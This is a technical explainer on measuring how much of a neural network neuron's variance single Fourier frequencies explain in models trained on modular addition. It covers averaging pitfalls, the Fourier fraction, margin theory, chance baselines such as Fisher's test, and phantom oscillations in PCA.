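The logit for c should follow cos w(a+b−c), which requires only the neuron's sum components. These have about a ninth of the variance, and the neuron's largest components don't directly help produce the answer. The output weights can isolate the sum components by combining many neurons. If a neuron's input waves have phase φ, as in ReLU(cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ)), its sum component has phase 2φ and its difference component has phase 0. He and colleagues found that the output weights of a trained neuron also have phase 2φ,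 so its contribution to the logit for c is its activation times cos(wc+2φ). When these contributions are added over many neurons with evenly spread φ, the waves in a or b alone at frequency k cancel, as does the difference component, and the sum components add up to a multiple of cos w(a+b−c).

As in the idealised neuron, the phase of the sum component in Nanda and Lieberum's neuron is twice that of the single-input waves, to within about 2 degrees. However, its difference component is much smaller than the idealised neuron's. One likely reason is that two of the attention heads in Nanda and colleagues' transformer already compute approximate degree-2 polynomials, so the neurons' inputs contain some product terms before the ReLU.

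Bias also changes how much variance each component explains. A neuron with a bias of 2 or more never reaches the bend, so its activation consists entirely of single-input waves. The eight terms then explain 100% of its variance, and the sum components explain 0%. At a bias of 0.5, the sum component explains about 4% of the variance, based on Nanda and Lieberum's approximate coefficients.

### Labels for single waves

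Bushnaq and colleagues count each wave separately instead of pooling the eight terms. They label each direction in a transformer's activations with the waves that explain its variance, for example "70% cos(7x+7y) + 30% cos(31x+31y)", where x and y are the two inputs.

These labels come from a two-dimensional Fourier transform over all 113² inputs. Because activations are real numbers, each complex coefficient is the conjugate of the one with both frequencies negated, and the two combine into one cosine with its own phase. This gives waves in x alone, waves in y alone, and waves of the form cos(jx+ky) and cos(jx−ky), each with a share of the variance.

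This notation works well for a direction that depends on the sum, because the label then has one term. A pure product would need two terms, a sum wave and a difference wave with nearly equal coefficients, so Bushnaq and colleagues use cos(x)cos(y) or sin(x)sin(y) when that makes the label shorter. The label for the idealised neuron would be roughly "37% cos(kx) + 37% cos(ky) + 22% cos(kx)cos(ky)".

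The labels leave out phases, so two directions that carry the cosine and the sine of the same angle get identical labels. Bushnaq and colleagues score a direction by the share of its variance that the largest single Fourier term explains, and treat a high share as a sign that the direction has one meaning. By this measure the idealised neuron scores only 37%, although nearly all its variance is at frequency k. That isn't a fault in the measure, which they applied to directions rather than to individual ReLU neurons, but it shows that one Fourier term can explain much less variance than one frequency does.

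### What slices and averages hide

Reducing the grid to a list can be misleading, even for a perfect sum component. This is true whether we fix b and look at the activation as a function of a, or average over b.

If a neuron's activation is cos w(a+b), averaging it over all b gives zero for every a, because the values are spread evenly over whole cycles of the cosine. The neuron then appears not to respond to a. If b is fixed instead, the activation is a cosine in a with phase wb, so one frequency explains 100% of the variance.

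Explaining 100% of the variance on a slice doesn't show that the neuron depends on a+b, because cos wa and cos w(a−b) also give perfect waves on every slice. The product of a cosine of frequency 14 in a and a cosine of frequency 35 in b does too, on any slice where the second factor isn't zero. We have to compare slices to tell these signals apart. As b increases, the peaks of cos w(a+b) move towards smaller a, those of cos w(a−b) move towards larger a, and those of cos wa don't move. The wave from the mixed product doesn't shift either, but its height changes, and it turns upside down when the factor in b becomes negative.

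For the idealised ReLU neuron, the share of variance that frequency k explains also depends on which slice we choose. When wb = 0, the activation is 1 + cos wa, which is never negative, so the share is 100%. When wb is a quarter turn, the activation is ReLU(cos wa) and the share is 84%. At a third of a turn, the share is 61%. At half a turn, the activation is zero everywhere, so there is no variance to explain and the share is undefined.

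If we instead average this neuron over b, frequency k explains 96.9% of the variance in the resulting list. This measures something different from the 96.2% for the full grid, because the averaged list retains only 38% of the neuron's variance. Averaging over b removes every component that depends on b, including all sum and difference components, and keeps only those in a alone.

Averaging over all pairs with the same sum has the same problem, with different components surviving. It keeps the waves in a+b, at every frequency, and removes everything else. For the idealised neuron, averaging |cos(w(a−b)/2)| gives 2/π and the single-input waves average to zero, so what remains is

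(2/π) · |cos(w(a+b)/2)|.

The averaged activation has variance (4/π²)·(½ − 4/π²) = 0.0384, or 11.4% of the original. Frequency k explains 95% of that remaining variance. A researcher who averaged first and then fitted one frequency could therefore report an FVE of 95%, although that wave explains 10.9% of the neuron's original variance. The same caution applies when researchers average a language model's activations over problems with the same sum. Researchers who report an FVE on averaged activations should also report the share of variance that remains after averaging.

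### Counting only the waves in a+b

The measure that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan call the Fourier fraction uses this average but keeps the original variance in the denominator. To compute it for a layer:

1. Sort the p² input pairs into p groups by their sum modulo p.
2. Replace each neuron's activation on a pair with that neuron's average over the pair's group.
3. Subtract the neuron's average over the whole grid.
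4. Square the results and add them up over all pairs and all neurons.
5. Divide by the sum of squares of the original activations, after subtracting each neuron's average from them.

The result is the share of the layer's variance that lies between groups when input pairs are grouped by their sum. It is 1 if every neuron's activation depends only on a+b. It equals the combined share of all the sum components, at every frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2, but can be computed without a Fourier transform. The measure counts 2 of the 8 terms at each frequency and doesn't require choosing key frequencies.

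A value of 1 is not a realistic target for a layer of neurons that receives a and b separately. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that even an ideal network with squaring in place of ReLU scores only 2/5. They have in mind the widest-margin network in the theorem by Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, in which each neuron responds to one frequency. With equal amplitudes, and leaving out phases because they don't affect the shares, such a neuron computes

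(cos wa + cos wb)² = 1 + ½cos 2wa + ½cos 2wb + cos w(a+b) + cos w(a−b).

The variances of the four waves are 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2, for a total of 5/4. The sum component has a variance of 1/2, which is 2/5 of the total. Since this fraction is the same for every neuron, it also holds for the layer.

Counting only the terms at a single frequency can exclude a neuron whose weights are perfectly tuned to that frequency. In the same expansion, the eight terms at frequency k explain 80% of this neuron's variance, and the remaining 20% is at frequency 2k. The neuron would therefore fall below the 85% cut-off that Nanda and colleagues used for their ReLU neurons.

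Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured the fraction during training in 20 networks with p = 31 and one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained each network on a random 80% of the pairs. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the fraction rose from 0.018–0.020 to 0.115–0.116. Over the same period, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 0% to 91.7–98.4%, while accuracy on training pairs stayed at 100%. By update 40,000, the fraction had levelled off at 0.119–0.120.

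The trained networks' fraction of 0.12 is about what a layer of ideal zero-bias ReLU neurons would have. Averaging such a neuron's activations over inputs with equal sums preserves 11.4% of the variance, and a layer made entirely of these neurons would have the same fraction. The figure is practically the same for p = 31 as for large p. A value of 0.12 is therefore not by itself evidence that a layer has barely begun to organise around a+b.

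The agreement doesn't prove that the trained neurons have this form, because a mixture of quite different neurons could also average 0.12. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's neurons have no explicit bias, but the weights for a and b can contain a constant part that acts as one, and both a bias and unequal amplitudes change the result. The fraction alone also can't show that a layer favours sums over differences, since the idealised neuron scores 11.4% on both. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan define a matching control for this that groups the pairs by a−b.

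The fraction rose mostly because other components shrank. The variance in waves of a+b grew by a factor of only 1.22 to 1.31, while the total variance fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. If only the variance in waves of a+b had changed, the fraction would have risen from about 0.019 to only about 0.024.

The measure can be low in a network's neurons and much higher at later stages. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also trained a one-block transformer with p = 113 and measured the fraction just before its final weights, where it rose by between 0.78 and 0.83 during training. At that point the network has combined its neurons, and the waves in a or b alone can cancel.

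### When a high fraction is not enough

The Fourier fraction measures how much of the variance depends on a+b, not whether the layer's activations differ for all p possible sums. For example, suppose every neuron in a layer has the activation cos w(a+b), with the same frequency and phase. The fraction is 1, its maximum, but the activations are the same for a sum of 3 as for a sum of p−3, so no set of output weights could produce different outputs for these two sums.

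For this reason Kumar and Sankaranarayanan add a second measurement, a refit. At regular points during training, they fit new output weights to the layer's activations on the training pairs by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They test these weights on the held-out pairs but never put them into the network, so the refit doesn't affect training.

In the 20 networks with p = 31, the refit first recorded 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks' own output weights didn't reach 90% until updates 9,631 to 11,665. In between, the neurons already contained enough information to answer unseen pairs, but the output weights weren't extracting it. While the training loss was still climbing to its peak, the Fourier fraction had made only 25–39% of its eventual gain, but the refit had passed 70% accuracy by update 6,000.

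A low fraction doesn't rule out good answers either. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan proved that for large enough primes p, a network can go from zero to nearly perfect held-out accuracy while its Fourier fraction stays on the order of 1/p. This means no single minimum fraction is necessary for high accuracy in every network. But their network is enormously wide and starts from weights chosen for the proof, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

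With a fixed penalty, the refit's result depends on the overall size of the activations as well as their pattern. In the transformer, the refit also reached 50% accuracy later than the network itself in every run. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan attribute this to the regression giving equal weight to all 56 frequencies, when the transformer's final activations carried only 7 to 13 of them at that stage. When they restricted the refit to the eight frequencies with the most variance on the training pairs, it was ahead of the network in all 10 runs.

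### More than two inputs

With n inputs, each input contributes a constant, a cosine and a sine at frequency k. Multiplying one of these from each input gives 3ⁿ products. Leaving out the constant product gives 3ⁿ − 1 terms, which is 8 for two inputs, 26 for three and 80 for four. Only two waves, a cosine and a sine, depend on the total of all the inputs. The others depend on fewer inputs or on combinations where some inputs are subtracted.

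The share of variance to expect from the sum components drops quickly as inputs are added. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the widest-margin theorem to n inputs, using networks that raise each neuron's weighted sum to the nth power. They again found that each neuron uses a single frequency. For three inputs, an ideal neuron computes (cos wa + cos wb + cos wc)³, where c is the third input. Its variance is 29.06, of which the wave in a+b+c accounts for 1.125. The Fourier fraction of the ideal network therefore falls from 40% with two inputs to 3.9% with three.

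The activation table also grows with the number of inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to add four numbers modulo 47, which has 47⁴ (about 4.9 million) possible input combinations. They looked for waves in the weights instead of the activations. Each neuron has a separate list of 47 weights for each of the four inputs, so a one-dimensional Fourier transform is enough. In the trained network, almost all the power in each neuron's lists was at a single frequency. This method avoids the question of which products to count, but it describes what goes into a neuron rather than its activation after the nonlinearity. The theorem requires 4(p−1) neurons for two inputs and 64(p−1) for four, which is 2,944 neurons when p is 47.

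## What has the measure found in networks trained on modular addition?

In the best-known results, from 2023, Nanda and colleagues used FVE as evidence that their transformer runs the clock algorithm. The values were high for single neurons, weighted sums of neurons and the logits. Researchers later found single-frequency neurons in simpler networks too, and there is now a partial theory of why they form.

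### Three figures for one transformer

The table sets out what each fit involves for the transformer with p = 113, leaving out constants.

| Signal | Values to fit | Waves in the fit | Free coefficients | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of one neuron | 12,769 | the eight terms at one key frequency | 8, plus the choice of frequency | over 85% for 433 of 512 neurons |
| One of ten weighted sums of neurons | 12,769 | one sum component with a fixed phase | 1 | 93.2–98.2% |
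| All the logits | 1,442,897 | cos(w(a+b−c)) at five key frequencies | 5 | 95% |

These percentages can't be ranked against each other because the neuron fits count waves in a alone and b alone as explained variance, while the other two count them as error. For the neuron whose formula Nanda and Lieberum wrote out, the eight terms together explain over 90% of the variance, but a single sum component could explain at most about 11%.

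The weighted sums do better because the output weights combine the neurons so that most of the single-input waves cancel. These waves are almost absent from the logits, where Nanda and colleagues found only 20 Fourier components of significant size, the four products at each of the five key frequencies. The ten sums correspond to ten directions in a 512-dimensional space. Nanda and colleagues picked these directions because the output weights depend almost entirely on them. The sums' high FVE doesn't measure how much of the layer's variance lies in the other 502 dimensions.

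The figures for the sums and for the logits are nearly the same measurement, so they are not independent confirmations of the clock algorithm. The output weights multiply each of the ten sums by its own wave in c, and the waves are orthogonal. The variance of the logits is therefore roughly proportional to the total variance of the ten sums, and the logits' FVE should be close to the pooled FVE of the sums. If the published amplitudes are on the same scale as the output weights, the pooled FVE is about 96.5%, compared with the 95% measured on the logits. A path that bypasses the neurons also contributes slightly to the logits and may explain the difference.

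### The 85% threshold and the 79 neurons below it

The 85% cut-off is a convention. It is easy to confuse with the share of neurons that pass it, which happens to be 84.6% (433 of 512).

A neuron can fall below the cut-off even if its input contains only one frequency. The idealised neuron ReLU(cos wa + cos wb) passes, with the eight terms explaining 96% of its variance. Subtracting 1 inside the ReLU leaves the neuron just as well tuned, but it fails because the eight terms now explain only about 70%. The neuron is then active on only about 18% of inputs, and its activation table consists of narrow peaks. Reproducing these peaks also requires waves at 2k, 3k and so on.

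The 79 neurons that fail in the actual transformer seem to have the opposite problem. In Balcells's plot they are active on nearly every input, so the ReLU passes their weighted sum on unchanged. If that sum contained only one frequency, the eight terms would explain all of its variance, so these neurons probably receive several frequencies at once. Balcells notes that they respond to the same key frequencies as the rest. A fit with all five key frequencies might therefore explain most of the variance that the single-frequency fit misses. These neurons do contribute to the network's performance, since leaving them out made the loss (the network's error score in training) about six times as large, though still tiny.

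The code for the neuron plot is missing, but Balcells's notebook contains a full calculation that can be used instead. The companion website, *grokking paper*, describes its code as the code for training the models, which doesn't settle how Nanda and colleagues computed the neuron fits. The notebook's results match the paper's total of 433 neurons and its count of 44 at frequency 14. The notebook also finds 93 neurons at frequency 35, 145 at 41, 87 at 42 and 64 at 52. But Balcells loaded a saved training run with the same five key frequencies, presumably the same network, so the match checks the arithmetic but can't show that a newly trained network would give the same result.

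In *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, a hobby-scale reproduction, a network trained from different random weights ended with the key frequencies 9, 33, 36, 38 and 55. The page describes about 85% of the network's neurons as "well-explained" by one frequency but doesn't define the phrase.

### How far the values vary between runs

Nanda and colleagues trained four more transformers of the same design from different random starts. Each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. The 30 fits of one sum component to one weighted sum each explained between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance.

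The FVE of the logits varied more widely, from 63.9% to 99.0%, across 27 networks with different amounts of training data, different primes, two layers or a different kind of regularisation (a technique that discourages overfitting). Nearly all of these networks had an accuracy above 99.95%.

The lowest value came from a network trained on 80% of the pairs. Its only listed key frequencies are 38 and 41, and the predicted waves explain an average of 94.1% of the variance in the sums at those frequencies. If these sums made up nearly all of the logits, the logits' FVE would also be near 94%. It is 30 percentage points lower, which suggests that the output weights also use a frequency that isn't listed. Nanda and colleagues chose key frequencies by looking for "nontrivial coefficients" in the output weights, which requires judgement, and omitting a single frequency can lower the FVE a great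 deal.

A network trained on 40% of the pairs shows the reverse. The logits' FVE is 94.9%, but its eight weighted sums average only 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 26.1 points. Seven sums at around 93% and one below 20% would produce about this average and spread. The average weights every sum equally, so one sum with little variance can lower it while hardly affecting the logits.

In three networks trained with 20% dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, Fourier components explained only 71–74% of the variance in the logits. The networks used eight or nine key frequencies and still got about 99.6% of answers right. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the networks needed more training, and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of its computation.

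### Why would a neuron settle on one frequency?

One answer comes from the maximum-margin theorem for networks that use squaring instead of ReLU. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gromov had already constructed by hand a solution in which each neuron has a single frequency and every available frequency appears in at least one neuron.

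The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, on the input pair where that gap is smallest. Scaling up all of a network's weights widens its margin, so margins are only comparable between networks with the same total weight. In the theorem that Edelman and colleagues describe, total weight means the L₂,₃ norm. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights form one vector, and the norm is the cube root of the sum of these vectors' cubed Euclidean lengths.

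Cubed length suits this network because it scales in the same way as a neuron's contribution to the scores. If all of a neuron's weights double, its squared sum becomes four times as large and its outgoing weights twice as large, so its contribution grows by a factor of eight, as does its cubed length. Large and small neurons with the same pattern of weights therefore contribute equally per unit of cubed length, and only the pattern remains to be optimised. The best pattern is a wave of one frequency. For k inputs, Li and colleagues use the matching norm, L₂,ₖ₊₁, because the output then grows with the power k+1 of the weights.

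Ordinary training doesn't satisfy these assumptions. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, penalises squares instead of cubes, so doubling a neuron's weights would multiply its penalty by four and its contribution to the output by eight. He and colleagues call the norm in the theorem non-standard. The theorem also concerns the margin over all p² pairs, while grokking experiments train on only some of them. The theorem describes the best possible network but doesn't prove that training will reach it.

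The evidence supports the theorem's prediction of single-frequency neurons better than its prediction that the widest-margin network uses every frequency. Single-frequency neurons appear even in ReLU networks and transformers, which are well outside the theorem's assumptions. But the transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses only five of the 56 frequencies. A shortage of neurons can't explain this, because the theorem requires 4 × 112 = 448 and the transformer has 512. The transformer also differs from the theorem's network in its attention heads, activation function, regularisation and share of training pairs, and the theorem gives no way to tell which of these differences matters.

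A neuron with small random weights starts with a little of every frequency. He and colleagues analyzed how these frequencies grow during training, assuming that neurons square their input and start with very small weights. They found that the frequencies in a neuron initially grow without affecting one another. Growth is fastest for a frequency that starts with a large amplitude and an output phase close to twice its input phase. Because growth accelerates, a small initial advantage is enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron. This process, which they call a lottery ticket mechanism, explains why the key frequencies differ between random starts.

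### How single-frequency neurons produce an answer together

He and colleagues trained networks with 512 ReLU neurons, and no attention or bias terms, on addition modulo p = 23. In the main experiments they trained on all 529 pairs, which left no unseen pairs for testing. All 11 frequencies appeared in the trained network. Among neurons that shared a frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle, and amplitudes were similar throughout.

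No single neuron can identify the right answer reliably. With squaring in place of ReLU, a neuron with frequency k and input phase φ adds to the score of answer c an amount proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)].

The first term in the brackets peaks at the right answer whatever φ is. The other two depend on φ and cancel when summed over neurons with evenly spread phases, as the unwanted waves do with ReLU. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote in which each voter is biased but the biases differ.

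The factor in front of the brackets doesn't cancel. He and colleagues proved that if all frequencies are equally represented, the total score of answer c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a+b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b],

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. With p = 23, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all others score −1. The network is always right, but it also gives raised scores to twice each input.

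Over all values of a, b and c, the three brackets in these scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so each one's share of the variance is proportional to its squared coefficient. The squared coefficients are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16, so the peak at the right answer accounts for exactly two thirds of the variance. Fitting cos(w(a+b−c)) at every frequency, with freely chosen amplitudes, would therefore give an FVE of 67% for a network that makes no mistakes. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues found is well above what perfect accuracy requires.

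After training, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU function with others and tested the network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to 4.1% with the identity function, which leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Random guessing among the 23 answers would give about the same accuracy as the identity function. The network can therefore do without the linear term z/2 in the ReLU's output, although that term accounts for about three quarters of the idealised zero-bias neuron's variance.

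He and colleagues tracked sparsity during training with the inverse participation ratio of the weights' Fourier coefficients. To compute it, each coefficient's square is divided by the sum of all the squares to give its share, and the squared shares are then added. Two coefficients with shares of 90% and 10% give 0.82, while the FVE of the larger one is 0.90. In a separate run, trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, neurons still contained several frequencies while the network was memorising. Weight decay then removed the weaker ones as accuracy on unseen pairs rose.

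### Other operations, other measures

The pattern is less regular for operations other than addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* covers transformers trained on a range of modular operations, including polynomials in a and b. The networks often combine the Fourier components found for simpler operations, but show no clear pattern for difficult polynomials that don't factorise.

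The comparison uses two measures of its own. One is Fourier Frequency Density, the share of cosine and sine components in a layer's weights whose size exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest one. A low density means that few frequencies stand out, so the density usually falls as the FVE of the top frequencies rises. But it doesn't measure how much the small components add up to. Suppose one of 56 frequencies has size 1 and the other 55 have size 0.4. With a cut-off of one half, the density is 1/56, or about 2%, which looks very sparse, but the largest frequency's share of the variance is only 1/(1 + 55 × 0.16), or about 10%.

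Fourier Coefficient Ratio measures how evenly each frequency is split between its cosine and sine. It is the smaller coefficient divided by the larger at each frequency, averaged over the frequencies. A layer with only cosines would score 0, and one with a perfect balance would score 1. FVE doesn't capture this balance because it adds the squared cosine and sine coefficients. The ratio doesn't account for the amount of variance at each frequency, so in a network with five key frequencies, the 51 minor ones dominate the average.

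Both measures also depend on the order of the inputs, so a high density for modular multiplication may only reflect the usual order of the numbers.

Operations on other groups require a broader definition of a Fourier component. One example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the operation is doing one rearrangement after another. Here matrices replace single waves, and one component can have up to 36 coefficients, compared with two for a frequency in modular addition. A component with more coefficients can fit far more variance by chance, so the same FVE is weaker evidence for it. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* analyses a network trained on this group and disputes an earlier interpretation of the same data.

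Researchers have also begun to encourage the Fourier pattern during training. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani report in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* that both transformers and recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, eventually learn Fourier multiplication. They penalized the absolute size of the Fourier coefficients of the input and output embeddings (an ℓ₁ penalty), which pushes many of the coefficients to zero. This made training up to three times faster and avoided grokking's long delay. Nanda and colleagues had earlier tried an ℓ₁ penalty on the ordinary weights, and none of those runs grokked. When a network is trained with the Fourier penalty, a high FVE in the embedding is partly due to the penalty, so it is weaker evidence of what the network would learn without it.

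## How high must the value be to rule out chance?

Even in random activations, the strongest frequency explains more than an equal share of the variance, because the researcher picks it after seeing the data. The size of this excess depends mostly on the number of inputs. With 113 inputs, the strongest frequency in random activations explains 8.2% of the variance on average. With seven inputs, such as the days of the week, it explains 61%.

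### What pure noise gives

Suppose a neuron's activations on N inputs are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution. If N is odd, there are m = (N−1)/2 frequencies. Projecting the activations onto orthonormal waves gives coefficients that are also independent and Gaussian with equal variance. Each frequency's energy is the sum of two squared coefficients, so it follows an exponential distribution. This distribution is the same for all m frequencies, so each explains 1/m of the variance on average.

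To find the average for the best frequency, think of m light bulbs whose lifetimes follow the same exponential distribution with mean 1. While all m bulbs are burning, the average wait for the first failure is 1/m. The next failure takes another 1/(m−1) on average, and so on until the last bulb, which takes 1. The longest lifetime therefore averages 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m. The lifetimes add up to m on average, and the way the total divides among the bulbs is independent of its size, so the largest share averages

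(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m) / m.

For m = 56 this is 4.61/56, or 8.2%. For m = 3 it is 1.83/3, or 61%.

Picking several frequencies adds to the effect. The best five of 56 frequencies explain about 30% of the variance in noise on average, while five frequencies chosen in advance explain 9%.

On the full 113 × 113 grid, noise spreads over 12,768 components, so the eight terms at one frequency explain only 0.06% of it on average, and the best of the 56 frequencies explains about 0.16%. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, 433 neurons have an FVE above 85%, far more than noise would give. An FVE of 10% would also be extraordinary on the grid, but it would be unremarkable for 113 inputs. Over seven weekdays, the best of the three frequencies always explains at least a third of the variance, so its FVE can't be as low as 10%.

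The FVE expected by chance also depends on whether neurons can use different frequencies. If each of 512 noise neurons uses its own best frequency, the mean FVE for 113 inputs is 8.2%. If they must all share one frequency, the pooled FVE of the best one is only about 2%, because the neurons' random peaks fall at different frequencies and average out.

Noise can pass some rules of thumb for spotting peaks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* counts a frequency as present when it has more than twice the variance it would have if variance were spread evenly across frequencies. In a single list of 113 noise values, seven or eight of the 56 frequencies would typically pass. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), which compares number embeddings across language models, divides each frequency's power by the median power across frequencies. In a single list of 1,000 noise values, the highest peak would be about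 ten times the median. If the power were summed over 1,000 independent embedding dimensions of such noise, the highest peak would be about 1.1 times the median.

### Fisher's test for the largest peak

Ronald Fisher published an exact test for this problem in 1929. The test uses a periodogram, which lists the energy at each frequency. The test statistic, g, is the largest share of the total energy at any single frequency. The test gives the probability that noise would produce a g at least as large as the one observed.

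The calculation uses the fact that the m shares of noise behave like the pieces of a stick of length 1 broken at m−1 random points. The first piece is longer than x only if all m−1 breaks fall beyond x, which has probability (1−x)^(m−1). Any of the m pieces could be the long one, so the probability that g exceeds x is at most

m · (1−x)^(m−1).

This bound counts the cases in which two pieces are both longer than x twice. Fisher's full formula subtracts the extra count, then makes further corrections for three or more pieces. If x is above one half, two pieces can't both be that long, so the bound is exact.

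For 113 inputs, a frequency must explain 12.0% of the variance for the probability to drop to 5%. For the seven weekdays, it must explain 87.1%. A researcher who names the frequency before looking at the data, for example because a theory predicts it, can leave out the factor m. This lowers the thresholds to 5.3% for 113 inputs and 77.6% for weekdays. The weekday threshold remains high because there are so few inputs.

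These thresholds are for one neuron. Among 10,000 neurons with purely random activations, about 500 would pass a 5% test. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of neurons. It keeps the probability of one or more false detections to at most 5%, whether or not the neurons are independent.

| Inputs | Frequencies | Best frequency in noise, on average | Threshold for one neuron | Threshold for 10,000 neurons |
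|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 61.1% | 87.1% | 99.9% |
| 31 | 15 | 22.1% | 33.5% | 65.5% |
| 113 | 56 | 8.2% | 12.0% | 25.6% |

For 113 inputs, the correction roughly doubles the threshold, which excludes few neurons if they really are close to pure waves. For the seven weekdays, it raises the threshold to almost 100%. With the 85% cut-off, about 675 of 10,000 noise neurons would pass for weekdays.

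Bonferroni can be too strict when the aim is to list many tuned neurons and a few mistakes are acceptable. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of false detections in the list. For a limit of 5%, it sorts the n neurons by their probabilities from Fisher's test, smallest first. It then finds the last neuron whose probability is at most 5% times its rank divided by n, and lists that neuron and every one before it. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but neurons in a layer share inputs, so their tests may not meet either condition.

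### A straight line also passes the test

Fisher's test compares a neuron's activations with independent noise, so a low probability shows only that they aren't independent noise. They could still follow a pattern that isn't a wave.

If a neuron's activation is n, the input number, then over many inputs the coefficient of the wave with frequency k is proportional to 1/k, so its energy is proportional to 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is π²/6, so the lowest frequency explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variance. The lowest three explain 83% and the lowest five 89%.

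With 113 inputs, Fisher's test gives this neuron a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²¹. The test correctly rejects noise, but the neuron represents size and has no cycle. With seven inputs, the lowest frequency explains 66% of the variance of a straight line, barely above the average for noise.

Smooth random signals can also give these values. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an independent random step. The expected energy of a long random walk at frequency k also falls as 1/k². A layer of neurons whose activations were independent random walks over the inputs would therefore have a pooled FVE of about 61% at frequency 1 and 83% at the lowest three frequencies combined.

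Smoothness is less likely to explain a high value in modular addition. It would favour frequencies 1, 2 and 3, but the lowest key frequency in Nanda and colleagues' transformer is 14. One-hot inputs also don't encode which numbers are neighbours. Smoothness is a more serious concern when neighbouring inputs are already similar, as dates, positions and quantities often are.

### Phantom oscillations

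Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the problem harder to notice because it finds the patterns with the most variance, and these can be waves even though the researchers didn't choose any. Shinn's 2023 paper "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis" describes such waves in data with no underlying oscillation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) explains that they can come from noise, from smoothness over time or space, or from small shifts between observations.

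Random walks are the standard example. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) cites proofs that their principal components are Fourier waves. If we centre each walk and apply PCA to many of them, component j is approximately a cosine with j half-cycles over the length of the walk. It explains 6/(π²j²) of the variance, which again gives 61% for the first component and 83% for the first three. Plotting the first component against the second gives a smooth parabola, and plotting other pairs gives looping figures called Lissajous curves, all of which are easily mistaken for a discovery about the network.

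That paper applies PCA to the behaviour of transformers during training, where the same curves can create apparent turning points. The researchers treated the trend they saw as meaningful only because it matched a trend in the networks' error on unfamiliar data. This precaution is sensible because the error measurement doesn't depend on PCA.

In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a published commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) endorse the warning. They point out that very different datasets can share a low-frequency profile and so produce similar components. They suggest more flexible methods that match the structure of the data better, but warn that these can find patterns that aren't there. One of their examples is jPCA, which looks for rotations in the joint activity of many neurons and can find them where none exist.

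A high share of variance in a few components does not rule out chance either. In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) studied data that drift over time but have no common factors. A few principal components explained nearly all the variation, and the standard criteria for choosing the number of factors wrongly indicated that a few factors were present.

According to Kitouni and colleagues, in phantom waves each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance. A circle needs two components with the same frequency, a cosine and a sine, so such a pair at a high frequency is better evidence of a real cycle.

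This check fails for smooth data on a cycle. If the similarity between two days' activations depends only on how far apart they are in the week, the principal components are exact Fourier waves in cosine–sine pairs. The resulting circle shows that Sunday's activations resemble Monday's, but not that the network calculates with angles. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) notes that for signals that don't wrap around, principal components rigorously match waves only in a limiting case.

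Kitouni and colleagues faced this problem with a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The leading principal components of its number embeddings form a helix. The researchers give two reasons for thinking that the components are meaningful. First, the network keeps most of its accuracy when they retain a fairly small number of components and set the rest to zero. This is weak evidence against phantom waves, because they tested binding energy, which changes mostly smoothly with the size of the nucleus, so smooth components of any shape would preserve much of the accuracy. Second, and more convincingly, the embeddings separate even from odd proton numbers, and a smooth signal can't alternate from one number to the next.

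### Shuffled labels and smooth surrogates

A baseline is more useful if it keeps everything about the data except the property in question. The simplest way to build one is to shuffle the input labels, recompute the largest share and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The shuffled lists contain the same activations, so the comparison accounts for their distribution as well as for picking the best frequency. For a whole layer, applying the same shuffle to every neuron and recording the highest share among them each time also accounts for screening many correlated neurons.

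Having only seven inputs limits this test too. There are 5,040 ways to order the weekdays, but shifting the labels around the cycle or multiplying them by a fixed number modulo 7 doesn't change the largest share. The largest share can therefore take at most 120 different values, so the test cannot give a probability below 1/120.

Shuffling destroys smoothness along with any waves, so a straight line over many inputs easily scores higher than its shuffled versions. Neuroscientists had a similar problem with the rotations found by jPCA. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* describes how researchers first checked these rotations by rearranging neurons' activity between experimental conditions. Others found that this failed to identify trivial rotations and proposed a shuffle that preserved the covariance between neurons. Later researchers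 judged that the earlier shuffles had destroyed the data and introduced a more elaborate one. Its results supported the view that the rotations weren't a by-product of simpler features.

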